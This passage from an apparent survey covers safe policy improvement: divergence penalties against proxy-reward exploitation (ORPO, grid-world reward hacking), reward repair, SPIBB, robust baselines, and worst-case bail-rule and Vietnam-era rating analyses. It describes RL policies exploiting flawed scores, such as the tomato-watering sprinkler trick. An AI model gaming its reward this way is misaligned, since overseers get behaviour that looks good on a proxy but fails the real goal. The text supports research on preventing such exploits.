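2. Train the discriminator to tell which of the two policies a given situation and action came from.
3. Use its confidence to estimate how much more often the current policy produces that situation and action, and subtract a charge that grows with this ratio from the proxy reward.
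4. Update the policy with PPO on the reduced reward.

They call the method ORPO. The anchor stays fixed, and in all three of these simulators the program also starts from the base policy.

The divergence estimate is weakest for the situations least like those under the base policy, where it matters most. These situations produce the largest ratios, but to keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty and drop the most extreme 1% of ratios at each end when they estimate the divergence. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's policies still entered some situations that the base policy never reaches, because the discriminator had too little training to recognize them. More training greatly reduced these visits and improved the policies' worst-case scores. In the lockdown and insulin simulators they detected no such visits, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare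 ones.

### How much of the possible gain the penalties captured

Laidlaw and colleagues trained five programs for each type and strength of penalty. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength for each type, with traffic and insulin rewards in thousands. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Training | Lockdown | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 | −2.28 | −72.6 |
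| Proxy, no penalty | −29.57 | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −12.20 | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −12.29 | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| KL on situations | −10.24 | −1.34 | −58.4 |
| Chi-squared on situations | −10.68 | −2.18 | −54.7 |
| KL on situations and actions | −11.73 | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −11.17 | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −2.65 | −0.93 | −43.4 |

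Without a penalty, optimization was disastrous in every simulator. Penalties on actions prevented this, but in the lockdown and insulin simulators they gave essentially no improvement on the base policy.

The last row, for programs trained directly on the true reward, gives an idea of how much improvement was available. The best penalty captured 84% of it in traffic (1.13 of 1.35), 86% for insulin, and 21% for lockdowns (2.02 of 9.61).

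The penalty explains only part of the missing 79%. The lockdown proxy contains no information about political cost, so optimizing it doesn't target that cost, however far the policy moves. Some of the shortfall is forgone gain in the sense used here, and some is gain that the proxy doesn't measure, but the experiments can't separate the two.

The last row isn't a strict upper limit either. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. There, the best penalized program scored 9.17, while the one trained on the true reward scored 8.54.

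The best type of distance varied too. Chi-squared on situations and actions, which the theorem supports, came first in traffic and insulin but third in the lockdown simulator. KL on situations alone came first there, though its lead over chi-squared on situations alone was smaller than the spread between training runs. In traffic, chi-squared on situations alone hardly beat the base policy, so a designer choosing one measure in advance could easily have picked a poor one.

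### The strength a designer could not have chosen

Every penalized result in that table uses the penalty strength that gave the best *true* reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer could not choose the strength this way, because the true reward is unknown during training.

Results at other strengths show what a wrong choice costs. These are for chi-squared on situations and actions:

| Strength, relative to the best | Lockdown | Traffic | Insulin |
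|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | not tested | −54.35 | −93.3 |
| One half | −27.16 | −1.35 | −55.2 |
| Best | −11.17 | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| 2.5 times | −11.65 | −1.38 | −50.9 |
| 5 times | −12.02 | −1.85 | −113.3 |
| Base policy, for comparison | −12.26 | −2.28 | −72.6 |

In the lockdown simulator, halving the best regularization strength made the result 16 points worse, while multiplying it by five made it less than one point worse. The traffic simulator was similar. Its median at half strength looks fine, but the standard deviation across the five runs was about 30, so at least one run must have failed badly. In both simulators, a designer unsure of the best strength would have done much better to choose one that was too strong than one that was too weak.

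The insulin results break this pattern. At five times the best penalty strength, the program did much worse than the base policy, although in theory a very strong penalty should return the base policy. This is probably because the program responds to an estimated distance, and a heavy penalty magnifies the errors in that estimate.

The theorem suggests a strength of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. A designer who believed the correlation $r$ was 0.8 would use a multiplier of 0.6. The nearest strengths tested captured about 67% of the available gain in traffic and 74% for insulin, but did slightly worse than the base policy for lockdowns. The best lockdown strength had a multiplier of 0.02, which the formula recommends only for a correlation above 0.999.

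These shares are probably a better estimate of what a careful designer would get than 84%, 86% and 21%. They still assume the designer knows the correlation, and measuring it requires true-reward data under the existing policy.

Liu and colleagues choose the assumed correlation without looking at the true reward. They train a policy for each of several values and keep the one with the best worst-case score. This gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for lockdowns and 0.9 for insulin. They acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing the correlation, and that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when the correlation is unknown.

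Their policies had better worst-case scores than ORPO's and stayed competitive on the true reward. The first result is partly built in, since their method optimizes the worst-case score. In a separate, more convincing test, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations and scored every policy on all of them. Over a wide range of correlations, their main method had the highest average and the least variation in both the traffic and lockdown simulators. The base policy had the lowest average at every correlation.

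One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known items, such as infections and restrictions. It reports the weights under which the policy would perform worst, which an official could use to decide what to check. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward included something other than the known items, as political cost is missing from the lockdown proxy.

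### When no penalty strength works

A penalty on distance from a base policy can fail at every strength. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a safe policy in a version without the exploit, an exploiting policy on the flawed score, and a good policy on the true reward. They then asked whether any penalty on distance from the safe policy would rank the good policy above the other two.

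The condition turns out to be simple. Measure score gains and distances from the safe policy, and write $J_G, D_G$ for the good policy and $J_X, D_X$ for the exploit. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the good policy beats the safe one if $\lambda < J_G/D_G$. If the exploit is further away, the good policy beats it when $\lambda > (J_X - J_G)/(D_X - D_G)$. Some $\lambda$ satisfies both only if

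$$\frac{J_X}{D_X} < \frac{J_G}{D_G},$$

so the exploit must gain less score per unit of distance than the good policy does. If the good policy gains 4 at a distance of 2, an exploit that gains 10 at a distance of 8 is controllable, with any $\lambda$ between 1 and 2. An exploit that gains 10 at a distance of 3 isn't. Any penalty strong enough to reject it also rejects the good policy.

Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test for ten training runs per world, using two methods to turn the trained networks into policies. With the first method, a suitable $\lambda$ existed in every run of one world and in no run of the other three. With the second, the share of runs with a suitable $\lambda$ ranged from zero to 60% across the four worlds. One world had no suitable $\lambda$ in any run under either method. Chi-squared did better than KL in two of the worlds and slightly worse in one.

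The test compares finished policies without retraining them under the penalty, so it can mislead in both directions. In the earlier top-rate example, with a penalty of 0.6 units of revenue per percentage point, a 50% rate scores above both 37% and 85%, so the penalty passes the test. But a search under that penalty would stop at about 65%, where real revenue is 40.9, compared with 44.4 at 50%. A search might also find a modest improvement near the safe policy even when the best policy is out of reach. The lockdown program's 21% may be an example.

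Results also depend heavily on the base policy. Opryshko and colleagues used a version of the tomato world with a bucket in place of the sprinkler, and found a suitable $\lambda$ in at most 30% of runs. Laidlaw and colleagues did very well in their version, but their base policy was a program trained on the true reward and then made to act at random 10% of the time, so it was close to good behaviour from the start. A government whose existing policy is far from the best one is in a situation more like the one Opryshko and colleagues studied.

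Their own method does not need a base policy to stay close to. Before the program learns from a new experience, it forecasts how it would behave with and without learning from it, and scores both forecasts by its current estimate of what is valuable. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all four grid worlds and three robot tasks. However, it needs initial data that contain no exploits, and it does not block an exploit that the initial estimate already rates as valuable.

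### Repairing the score

If the proxy reward omits something important, one could add the missing term instead of penalizing distance from the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) propose a way to do this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method optimizes a policy for the flawed proxy, then asks a person whether a run of that policy or a run of the base policy is better. It uses the answers to learn a correction that is added to the proxy, then repeats the process.

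The correction stays near zero wherever the proxy already matches the person's preferences. Where the two differ, it mainly lowers the score of the run the person rejected, and doesn't raise the score of the preferred one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this because most known exploits come from scores that are too high for some bad behaviour. On simulators from the same benchmark family, they report better policies than learning a score from scratch, with far fewer comparisons. The comparisons came from a statistical model of preferences, not from people.

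This looks promising for lockdowns. The base policy is a point of comparison rather than a limit, so the program may eventually move as far from it as the repaired score justifies. An official comparing two simulated epidemics could easily object that one of them would bring down the government. But people can object only to what the simulation shows them. If the simulator leaves out people who move away to avoid a tax, the run with the 85% rate looks excellent, and the official will probably prefer it.

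### When the simulator is wrong as well

All of these experiments train and evaluate a policy in the same simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem likewise assumes that the score is wrong but the environment is right. A policy designer's model of the environment is usually wrong too, which makes the measured distance from the base policy wrong as well.

Suppose the cautious policy from earlier is a tax reform. It had a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.45, a divergence of 0.25 and a guaranteed true gain of 0.19. Suppose also that 1% of top earners live abroad under the existing tax. The simulator doesn't model emigration, so the share stays at 1% there, but in the real country it would rise to 20%. That change alone gives a real chi-squared divergence of at least 3.6. Even if the whole proxy gain of 0.45 were real, the bound would be (0.45 − 1.15)/0.8, or −0.87, so the reform could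 do serious harm despite the improvement guaranteed by the designer's calculation.

More training would not help, because it would only make the discriminator's estimate of the simulated distance more accurate. Opryshko and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in the tomato world, where their method prevented the exploit only when they scored its forecasts with a model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.

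Penalizing departures from the base policy in both situations and actions is more reliable here than penalizing departures in situations alone, because a government knows its own actions exactly. The federal planner of Trott and colleagues cut pandemic payments by 94% in a simulator that did not model households. A penalty on situations alone could not have reflected any hardship this caused, but one that included actions would have counted the cut itself.

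If the base policy were a single fixed statute, that penalty would be infinite for any change, as it is with KL. The lockdown experiment avoids this because its base policy blends the strategies of several governments, so it gives some probability to many levels of restriction. A base policy built from other countries' tax schedules, like the reference distribution a quantilizer would need, would also give a finite penalty for every rate that one of those countries has tried.

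## Keeping the old rule where evidence is thin

A divergence penalty applies with the same strength across the whole policy, but a simulator is usually accurate in some situations and unreliable in others. A tax simulator might predict well how wage earners respond to a small change but be based on almost no data about business owners. A penalty strong enough to prevent risky changes for business owners would then also discourage safe improvements for wage earners. The alternative is to limit changes separately for each situation, so that the new rule departs from the existing one only where the evidence supports it.

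### Judging both rules by the same model

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from a simulator with a separate error bound for each action in each situation. The bound limits how far the simulated odds of what happens next can be from the real odds. Any model within these bounds counts as plausible. They then look for the policy $\pi$ whose improvement over the existing policy $\pi_0$ is largest in the least favourable plausible model:

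$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{m}\;\big[V_m(\pi) - V_m(\pi_0)\big],$$

where $V_m(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ if model $m$ is right. Keeping the existing policy scores exactly zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the real world is among the plausible models, the new policy cannot do worse than the old one.

The usual, stricter test for a safe replacement compares the new policy's value in its worst model with the old policy's value in its best model. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, an uncertain event adds or subtracts 10 under either policy, and the new policy earns 1 more in a part of the problem that the simulator models accurately.

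| Plausible model | Old policy | New policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Unfavourable | −10 | −9 | 1 |

The usual test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, even though it is better in both models. It would even reject an exact copy of the old policy. Taking the difference between the two policies within each model removes the uncertainty they share, just as an error that is the same everywhere cancels when we compare simulated and real gains.

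The best policy under this criterion may be a lottery. Suppose one reform gains 1 if model A is right and nothing if model B is right, and the gains from another reform are reversed. Neither reform alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin flip guarantees an expected gain of one half under either model.

The criterion is also hard to compute. To find the worst model for a single policy, a program can work backwards from the future and pick the worst odds separately in each situation. It can't do that here, because the same model has to be bad for the new policy and good for the old one. Odds that hurt the new policy in some situation may also hurt the old one, and the net effect depends on how often each policy reaches that situation, which depends on the odds everywhere else. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves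 every case in a time that stays practical as the problem grows.

One shortcut is to treat the simulator as exact for every action the existing policy takes. The existing policy's value is then a fixed number, and the problem becomes an ordinary worst-case calculation that a computer can finish quickly. The safety guarantee depends on this assumption, which is reasonable if the data came from running the existing policy for a long time. It is less reasonable for rare situations such as a pandemic, where even the existing policy has a short record.

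They tested the shortcut on a simulated website and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. On the website problem, optimizing the simulator directly could do much worse than the existing policy when there were few samples, while the shortcut reliably improved on it. In the battery problem, the physics of charging is well understood and only prices are uncertain. This makes it more like a tax code, where the arithmetic of a return is known exactly. The shortcut did best on the battery problem in most cases, but each result averages only five runs.

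### Counting observations

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and des Combes, 2019) proposes a simpler method, SPIBB, which measures the evidence by counting examples. Wherever the data contain fewer than $N$ examples of an action in a situation, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions with at least $N$ examples.

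In this example, a situation has three possible actions and the cut-off is $N = 10$. The last column shows what a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ would produce from the same estimates.

| Action | Old probability | Times seen | Estimated value | SPIBB | Greedy rule | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 |

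The greedy rule always picks action C, based on only two observations. SPIBB keeps the probability of C at 0.1 and puts the remaining 0.9 on B. Its gain over the old policy is 0.6 × (1.2 − 1.0) = 0.12 whatever C is worth, because both policies choose C equally often. If C is worth 0, the greedy rule scores 0, the old policy 0.96 and SPIBB 1.08. If C is worth 3, SPIBB scores 1.38, which is 1.62 less than the greedy rule.

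The KL penalty more than quadruples the probability of C. It would do the same if C had been tried 2,000 times, because the formula uses only the old probabilities and the estimated values.

The choice of $N$ is a matter of judgement. Petrik and colleagues give a formula for how wrong the estimated odds of the next situation could be after $n$ observations of an action:

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{|X|\,|A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}},$$

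where $|X|$ is the number of situations, $|A|$ the number of actions and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails somewhere. The error runs from 0 to 2, where 2 means that the estimate puts all its probability in the wrong places. With ten situations, three actions and 95% confidence, ten observations leave a possible error of 1.63, and 50 leave 0.73. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 2,700. A cut-off of ten may work well in practice, but this formula gives it little support.

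Another sign of thin evidence is disagreement between policies that all seem to perform well. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) use half of the data to find the best-scoring policy and every other policy that scores nearly as well. For each of these near-optimal policies, they create a version that abstains where it disagrees with the best-scoring one. They use the other half of the data to pick the best version, with a small bonus for each abstention. To improve on an existing rule safely, they follow that rule wherever the chosen version abstains, then test the combined policy on fresh data. They adopt it only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its improvement is above zero.

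They tested this on synthetic data with five bonus sizes from 0 to 0.20, and made the confidence interval stricter to allow for the repeated attempts. In more than 2,000 runs, the method adopted a policy worse than the existing one at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more observations, it found larger improvements than the alternatives did, and found them more often. With 500 or fewer, skipping the abstentions and testing only the best-scoring policy worked better.

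Both methods need an existing policy that sometimes treats people with the same record differently. SPIBB can only shift probability toward actions that appear in the data. The error bound of Sawarni and colleagues grows with $1/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest probability that anyone in the data had of receiving either treatment. If that probability falls from 50% to 5%, the same bound requires roughly a hundred times as much data. If a statute treats everyone with the same record alike, $\kappa$ is zero. The data also contain no examples of an alternative for any record, so SPIBB returns the statute unchanged.

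### A bail rule with no exceptions

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) address this problem for the Public Safety Assessment, a rule that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide what to do with people who have just been arrested. The rule uses nine risk factors, including age and criminal history but not race or gender, to score the risk that a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime.

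The violence score is a simple sum:

| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Current offence is violent | 2 (3 if aged 20 or under) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |

A person with four or more points gets a violence flag, which automatically results in a cash bail recommendation. For most other people, a table combines the two remaining scores, each from 1 to 6. If both are below 5, the recommendation is a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying. Otherwise it is cash bail. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

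The data come from a randomized trial with one judge and 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the assessment in 948 of these cases, chosen at random. The judge gave a signature bond in 1,410 cases and cash bail in 481. About 6% of the people in each group, 109 in total, were later involved in new violent crime.

The randomized trial does not settle the matter, because it randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, not what the assessment contained. Everyone with four points had a flag and nobody with three points did. The trial can therefore estimate the effect of showing the judge a flag for someone with five points, compared with showing no assessment. It has no cases in which the judge saw an assessment without a flag for someone with five points.

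Standard methods for learning policies from data fail for decisions that the existing rule never makes. They weight each observed case by one over the probability that the person would receive that decision, so that the few people who received a rare decision represent everyone who might have received it. When that probability is zero, the weight is undefined.

### Bounding outcomes nobody has seen

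Ben-Michael and colleagues fill the gap with much weaker assumptions than a single prediction would need. They assume only that the unseen effects belong to some broad family, then work out every value consistent with that family and the data.

One such assumption is smoothness. If $\tau(a, x)$ is the effect of recommendation $a$ on people with $x$ points, smoothness means that

$$|\tau(a,x) - \tau(a,x')| \le \lambda_a\,|x-x'|$$

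for some constant $\lambda_a$. Each extra point can change the effect by at most $\lambda_a$, so the range of possible effects widens with distance from the data.

To choose the constants, Ben-Michael and colleagues took the largest jump between neighbouring estimates and tripled it. For people without a flag, the estimates at zero to three points were nearly level, which gave a constant of 0.047. The effect of leaving someone with four points unflagged is therefore within 4.7 percentage points of the effect at three points, and the effect at five points is within 9.4 percentage points of it. These ranges then widen to allow for sampling error. For people with a flag, the estimate jumped sharply between five and six points, which gave a constant of 1.3. An effect can only lie between −1 and 1, so this constant barely narrows the range of possible effects of flagging people with three points.

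The jump behind the larger constant may be mostly noise, because only about one flagged person in twenty had six points. Any noise there made the method more cautious, which is a safe way to fail. The smaller constant is more of a concern, because the method estimates it only from people with zero to three points but applies it to people with four and five. If effects change more quickly among people with longer records, the real effect could fall outside the range. Tripling the constant adds some margin, but the data cannot show whether it is enough.

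Additivity is a different assumption: each risk factor contributes a fixed amount, regardless of the other factors. In an invented example, a simpler rule flags only people with both a pending charge and an earlier conviction. Among unflagged people, 97% of those with neither factor avoid new violence, as do 95% of those with only a pending charge and 94% of those with only a conviction. The factors lower the rate by two and three points respectively, so additivity predicts that 92% of people with both would avoid violence without a flag. If the records show that only 90% do so with a flag, removing the flag is an improvement. But the records cannot show how a flag would affect people with only one factor, because none of them has ever been flagged.

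Given these ranges, the method picks the rule that minimizes *worst-case regret*, the most the new rule could lose relative to the existing one. It evaluates each candidate using the observed outcomes where the candidate agrees with the existing rule and the worst outcome in the range where it disagrees. The existing rule has a worst-case regret of zero, so the method keeps it unless an alternative is better even under those worst outcomes.

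Petrik and colleagues use the same principle, but the calculation is easier here because each arrest is a separate case and the decision in one does not change the next. As with their method, the safe rule gives up some of the possible gain. In a numerical example with a known answer, it raised welfare by 2.5%, while the best rule would have raised it by 4.2%. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the forgone gain is at most proportional to the width of the ranges, so weaker assumptions, which widen the ranges, protect against more errors but give up more improvements.

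### Which parts of the bail rule changed

Whether a change is safe depends on how bad a new violent crime is compared with a flag. A flag makes detention more likely, which costs the county money and can cause the defendant to lose a job or a home. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the harm of a flag at 1 and tried a range of values for the harm of a violent crime. They mainly used a confidence level of 80%.

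| Part of the rule | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points needed for a flag | Smoothness | Rises from 4 to 6 if a crime costs 1 to 11 times as much as a flag, otherwise stays at 4 |
| Points for each risk factor | Additive effects | Less or no weight on earlier violent convictions at low crime costs, no change from 5 times upward |
| Points for each risk factor, with the cost on cash bail instead of the flag | Additive effects | No change |
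| Table that recommends bond or bail | Additive effects | No change, except when a crime costs no more than a bail recommendation |

Raising the threshold to six points would remove 95% of the flags. Removing a flag saves 1 for certain, so the change is safe as long as the worst-case increase in violent crime, multiplied by the cost of a crime, stays below 1. Because the switch happens at a cost of 11, the worst case among people who would lose their flag must be an increase of about 1/11, or nine percentage points. Most of that increase reflects uncertainty about the effect rather than evidence that flags prevent crime.

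The two successful changes conflict for many reasonable judgments of how bad a violent crime is relative to a flag. A county that considered a violent crime eight times as bad as a flag would remove nearly all the flags under the smoothness analysis and change nothing under the additive one. Both analyses use the same cases and confidence level, so the difference comes from the form of the assumption and the kind of change considered. A county that considered a violent crime 20 times as bad would keep the old rule under both.

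Every change to the flag makes the rule more lenient, partly because a flag counts as a loss in itself. Another reason is that the data contain far more information about unflagged people than about flagged ones, who make up only 16% of the cases.

The third row of the table weakens the case for reform. Most of the harm of a flag comes from detention, so it makes more sense to count the harm when the judge requires cash bail than when the defendant is flagged. When Ben-Michael and colleagues did this, they found no safe improvement unless they ignored sampling error. The assessment had only small effects on the judge and the defendants, so nobody can say with confidence how much detention a different flag would prevent. The more lenient threshold is therefore an improvement mainly if flags are bad in themselves.

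The old rule left even less evidence for changing the recommendation table. Nobody with a score of 5 or 6 on either scale was ever recommended a signature bond, so the method had to assume the worst about leniency for them. Stricter recommendations were possible in principle for some people in the middle of the table, but only three people with a new-crime score of 3 and two with a missed-court score of 2 had been recommended cash bail.

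Some existing rules are therefore much easier to improve from their own records than others. The violence flag adds up several factors, and no single factor triggers it, so each factor appears among both flagged and unflagged people. In the recommendation table, one high score is enough for cash bail, so there are no lenient cases with a high score to learn from. But even for the flag, if pairs of risk factors can interact, only 28 cases (1.5%) have a combination for which the data determine the effect both with and without a flag. More than three-quarters of the maximum uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

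For a finite sample, the theorem limits how far the new rule can fall short of the old one, but that limit is at least $14\,C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ per case, where $C$ is the largest utility at stake in one case, $n$ is the number of cases and $\delta$ is the chance that this part of the guarantee fails. With 1,891 cases and the largest $\delta$ allowed (37%), this is $0.32\,C$, and $C$ is at least 1. Removing 95% of the flags saves only about 0.15 per case, so the loss the theorem permits is more than twice the saving. Such bounds are usually very loose. In practice, the protection comes from the worst-case ranges, which depend on the smoothness or additivity assumption.

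### Groups that end up worse off

A new rule can be no worse than the old one on average and still make many people worse off. In the bail case, a higher threshold benefits arrestees who would otherwise be flagged but might harm others, including victims of additional crimes, and the average offsets the harms against the benefits. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not protect subgroups, and that protecting them might leave less room for overall improvement.

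Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, limit the share of the population in groups that a new rule makes worse off. A group here means everyone with the same recorded characteristics. Their example has two groups of equal size:

| Policy | Change for group A | Change for group B | Average change | Share in groups made worse off |
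|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | +4 | −2 | +1 | 50% |
| II | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0% |

A test based on averages cannot distinguish these policies, even with perfect data.

Since the real effects are uncertain, Jia and colleagues use a Bayesian model, which updates initial beliefs about how outcomes depend on decisions (the prior) with the data. For every group and possible decision, the updated model gives an expected gain and a probability that the change does harm. The method then maximizes the total expected gain, subject to a cap $\epsilon$ on the average probability of harm. It therefore favors the changes that bring the most expected gain for the risk they add.

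Suppose one change would bring half the population an expected gain of 10 with a standard deviation of 10, and another would bring the other half an expected gain of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the probability of harm is 16% for the first half and under 0.1% for the second. Making both changes gives an average risk of 8% across the population. Under a cap of 5%, the designer can make only the second change and forgoes most of the expected gain. The cap limits the probability of harm but ignores its size, so a small loss counts as much toward the cap as an equally likely catastrophic one.

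Jia and colleagues applied the method to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used in the Vietnam War to rate the security of each region from 1 to 5. The system used a series of fixed tables to combine 20 scores on matters such as enemy activity, public health and the local economy. Air force commanders used the ratings when choosing targets and were more likely to bomb regions with low ratings. In a 2018 study of the ratings, the economists Dell and Querubin found that the bombing was largely counterproductive, increasing insurgent activity and reducing civic engagement.

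The data cover 1,954 regions in the last quarter of 1969 and outcomes from January 1970. Commanders targeted 1,024 of the regions. As with the bail rule, the tables gave the same rating to every region with the same scores, so the method had to extrapolate. The method could change the entries in the tables but not the order in which the system combined them, and a better score could never lead to a lower security rating.

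At a cap of 10%, the learned tables rated most regions as more secure than the original did, and generally gave less weight to military factors and more to social and economic ones. This agrees with Dell and Querubin's findings, since higher ratings would probably have meant fewer air strikes. Loosening the cap changed more of the table and raised the expected benefit, but that benefit is the fitted model's estimate, and nobody can test the revised tables on the war. The analysis also assumes that commanders would have responded to the new ratings as they did to the old ones. If nearly every region had suddenly become "secure", they might have stopped relying on the ratings, which is the problem Lucas described.

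A cap on risk sometimes raises the average benefit. In simulated experiments with few observations or noisy outcomes, Jia and colleagues got better average results with a cap of around 5% than with no cap, because the cap stopped the designer from acting on noise. This worked when the data included people who had received each treatment. When the method had to extrapolate, the result depended more on the prior. Under the same cap, a prior that assumed smoother effects led the method to extrapolate further and put more groups at risk.

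### Limiting harm to individuals

A policy that helps every group on average can still harm individuals. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. It raises the group's average, so a limit on harm to groups would allow it. They instead limit the probability that a person receives the new treatment and does worse than they would have without it.

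Nobody can observe this harm directly, because each person either receives the treatment or does not. Only a range is possible. If the outcome is simply good or bad, the share of people harmed can be no larger than the share who do badly with the treatment, and no larger than the share who do well without it:

$$\text{share harmed} \;\le\; \min\{\,1-\mu_1,\;\mu_0\,\},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the shares with good outcomes with and without treatment. Suppose a job programme raises the share of people who find work from 70% to 80%. It might help 10% of people and harm nobody, or help 30% and harm 20%. A trial would produce the same employment figures in both cases. If the limit on harm is 5% and these people cannot be told apart, a cautious designer can offer the programme to at most a quarter of them, since 20% of a quarter is 5%.

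The method decides case by case, by comparing each new person with people from a randomized trial. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Fit any model that predicts how well people do with the treatment.
2. Among treated people from the trial who were not used to fit the model, count those who did badly even though the model rated them at least as promising as the new person.
3. Add one to this count and divide by one plus the number of treated people in the comparison. Treat the new person only if the result is no larger than the limit.

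With 199 treated people in the comparison and seven such bad outcomes, the result is 8/200, or 4%. If the limit is 5%, the new person gets the treatment. With 12 bad outcomes, the result would be 6.5%, and the person would stay under the existing arrangement. The full method also uses untreated people, choosing for each kind of person whichever group gives the tighter bound on harm.

The guarantee holds for a finite sample even if the prediction model is poor, as long as the trial was properly randomized and the new people resemble its participants. A poor model only makes the method treat fewer people or choose them badly. This is a clear advantage over the bail analysis, where a wrong smoothness constant can invalidate the guarantee. Jin and Egami prove that, with a good model and enough data, the method achieves the highest average welfare possible under the limit.

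However, the limit applies to the share of the whole population that is harmed, not the share of people treated. If a 5% limit leads the designer to treat 10% of the population, half of the people treated could be harmed without violating the guarantee. The method also covers only outcomes with two values, so it can distinguish a small loss of income from ruin only if someone first chooses a cutoff between them.

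It also doesn't work for a rule without exceptions. Jin and Egami extend it from trials to ordinary records, but still require that everyone had some chance of receiving either treatment. In Dane County, that would have meant randomly assigning the flag itself to people with, say, four or five points. Such a trial would be hard to justify if flags prevent violence, but it would replace the smoothness assumption with data on the people the new threshold would affect.

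## Central-bank interventions small enough to forecast

A central bank departs slightly from its usual behaviour almost every month, and those departures provide data on the effects of small changes. The Dane County bail rule had no such exceptions to learn from. Leeper and Zha used the US Federal Reserve's departures to estimate how far it could stray from its habits before a model fitted to past data became unreliable. The result is an economists' version of a trust region, centred on the existing *regime* (the Fed's regular way of responding to the economy) rather than on the current interest rate.

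### Measuring a decision against past surprises

In Leeper and Zha's theory, people cannot see the regime, so they infer it from what the central bank does. The *direct effects* of a decision are those that occur while people's beliefs about the regime stay the same. If the decision convinces people that the regime has changed, they also set prices and spend differently, which adds *expectations-formation effects*. A linear model fitted under one regime captures only the direct effects and misses the changes in behaviour that Lucas warned about. An intervention is *modest* if it does not noticeably shift people's beliefs about the regime.

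The test for modesty has five steps:

1. Fit a linear model to a period when a single regime was probably in force. Leeper and Zha use monthly US data from 1959 to 1998 on output, consumer prices, unemployment, the money stock, commodity prices and the federal funds rate (the short-term interest rate the Fed controls).
2. Split the Fed's behaviour each month into its usual response to the money stock and commodity prices, and a remainder called the *policy shock*. This assumes that the Fed cannot observe output, consumer prices or unemployment within the month, and that those three do not react to policy within the month.
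3. Choose a future path for the funds rate and calculate the shocks that would produce it.
4. Project how much those shocks would change each variable by the end of the period, here four years.
5. Divide that change by the usual spread of such changes under the existing regime.

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the shock in month $t$, measured in standard deviations, and let $c_s$ be the effect of a one-unit shock on some variable $s$ months later. Over $K$ months, the statistic for that variable is

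$$Z = \frac{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} c_s\,\varepsilon_{K-s}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} c_s^2}}.$$

Under the existing regime, $Z$ has a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time. In their 2002 working paper, Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if $Z$ is within that range. The published version is slightly stricter because it also excludes values of $Z$ close to −2 or 2.

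Because $c_s$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, a model that understates every effect of policy by half still gives the right $Z$. The size of $Z$ also cannot exceed the square root of the sum of the squared shocks, whatever the pattern of effects. $Z$ is more vulnerable to errors in the estimate of the Fed's usual response, which determines the shocks. In that equation, the estimated coefficient on the funds rate is 101, but the 68% interval runs from −12 to 169. Leeper and Zha say their conclusions depend on the model's overall responses, not on any single coefficient.

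Leaving the interest rate unchanged can be a very large intervention when measured against the existing policy regime, even though a cap on changes in the rate would allow it. In September 1990 the funds rate was 8.20%. To hold it there for four years while the economy changed, the Fed would have had to resist its usual responses more and more strongly, with shocks averaging over two standard deviations in the final year. The statistics are −7.09 for output, −4.51 for prices and 6.69 for unemployment.

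### Large and brief, or small and steady

Leeper and Zha checked the statistic in a simulated economy with two regimes, where money grows about 3% a year in one and 13% in the other. People start 98% sure that the low-growth regime is in force. The table gives results after four years, in standard deviations of the direct effect.

| Shocks to money growth | Modesty statistic, prices | Modesty statistic, output | Effect of changed beliefs on prices | Effect of changed beliefs on output |
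|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for 48 months | 4.53 | 3.45 | 0.86 | −3.50 |
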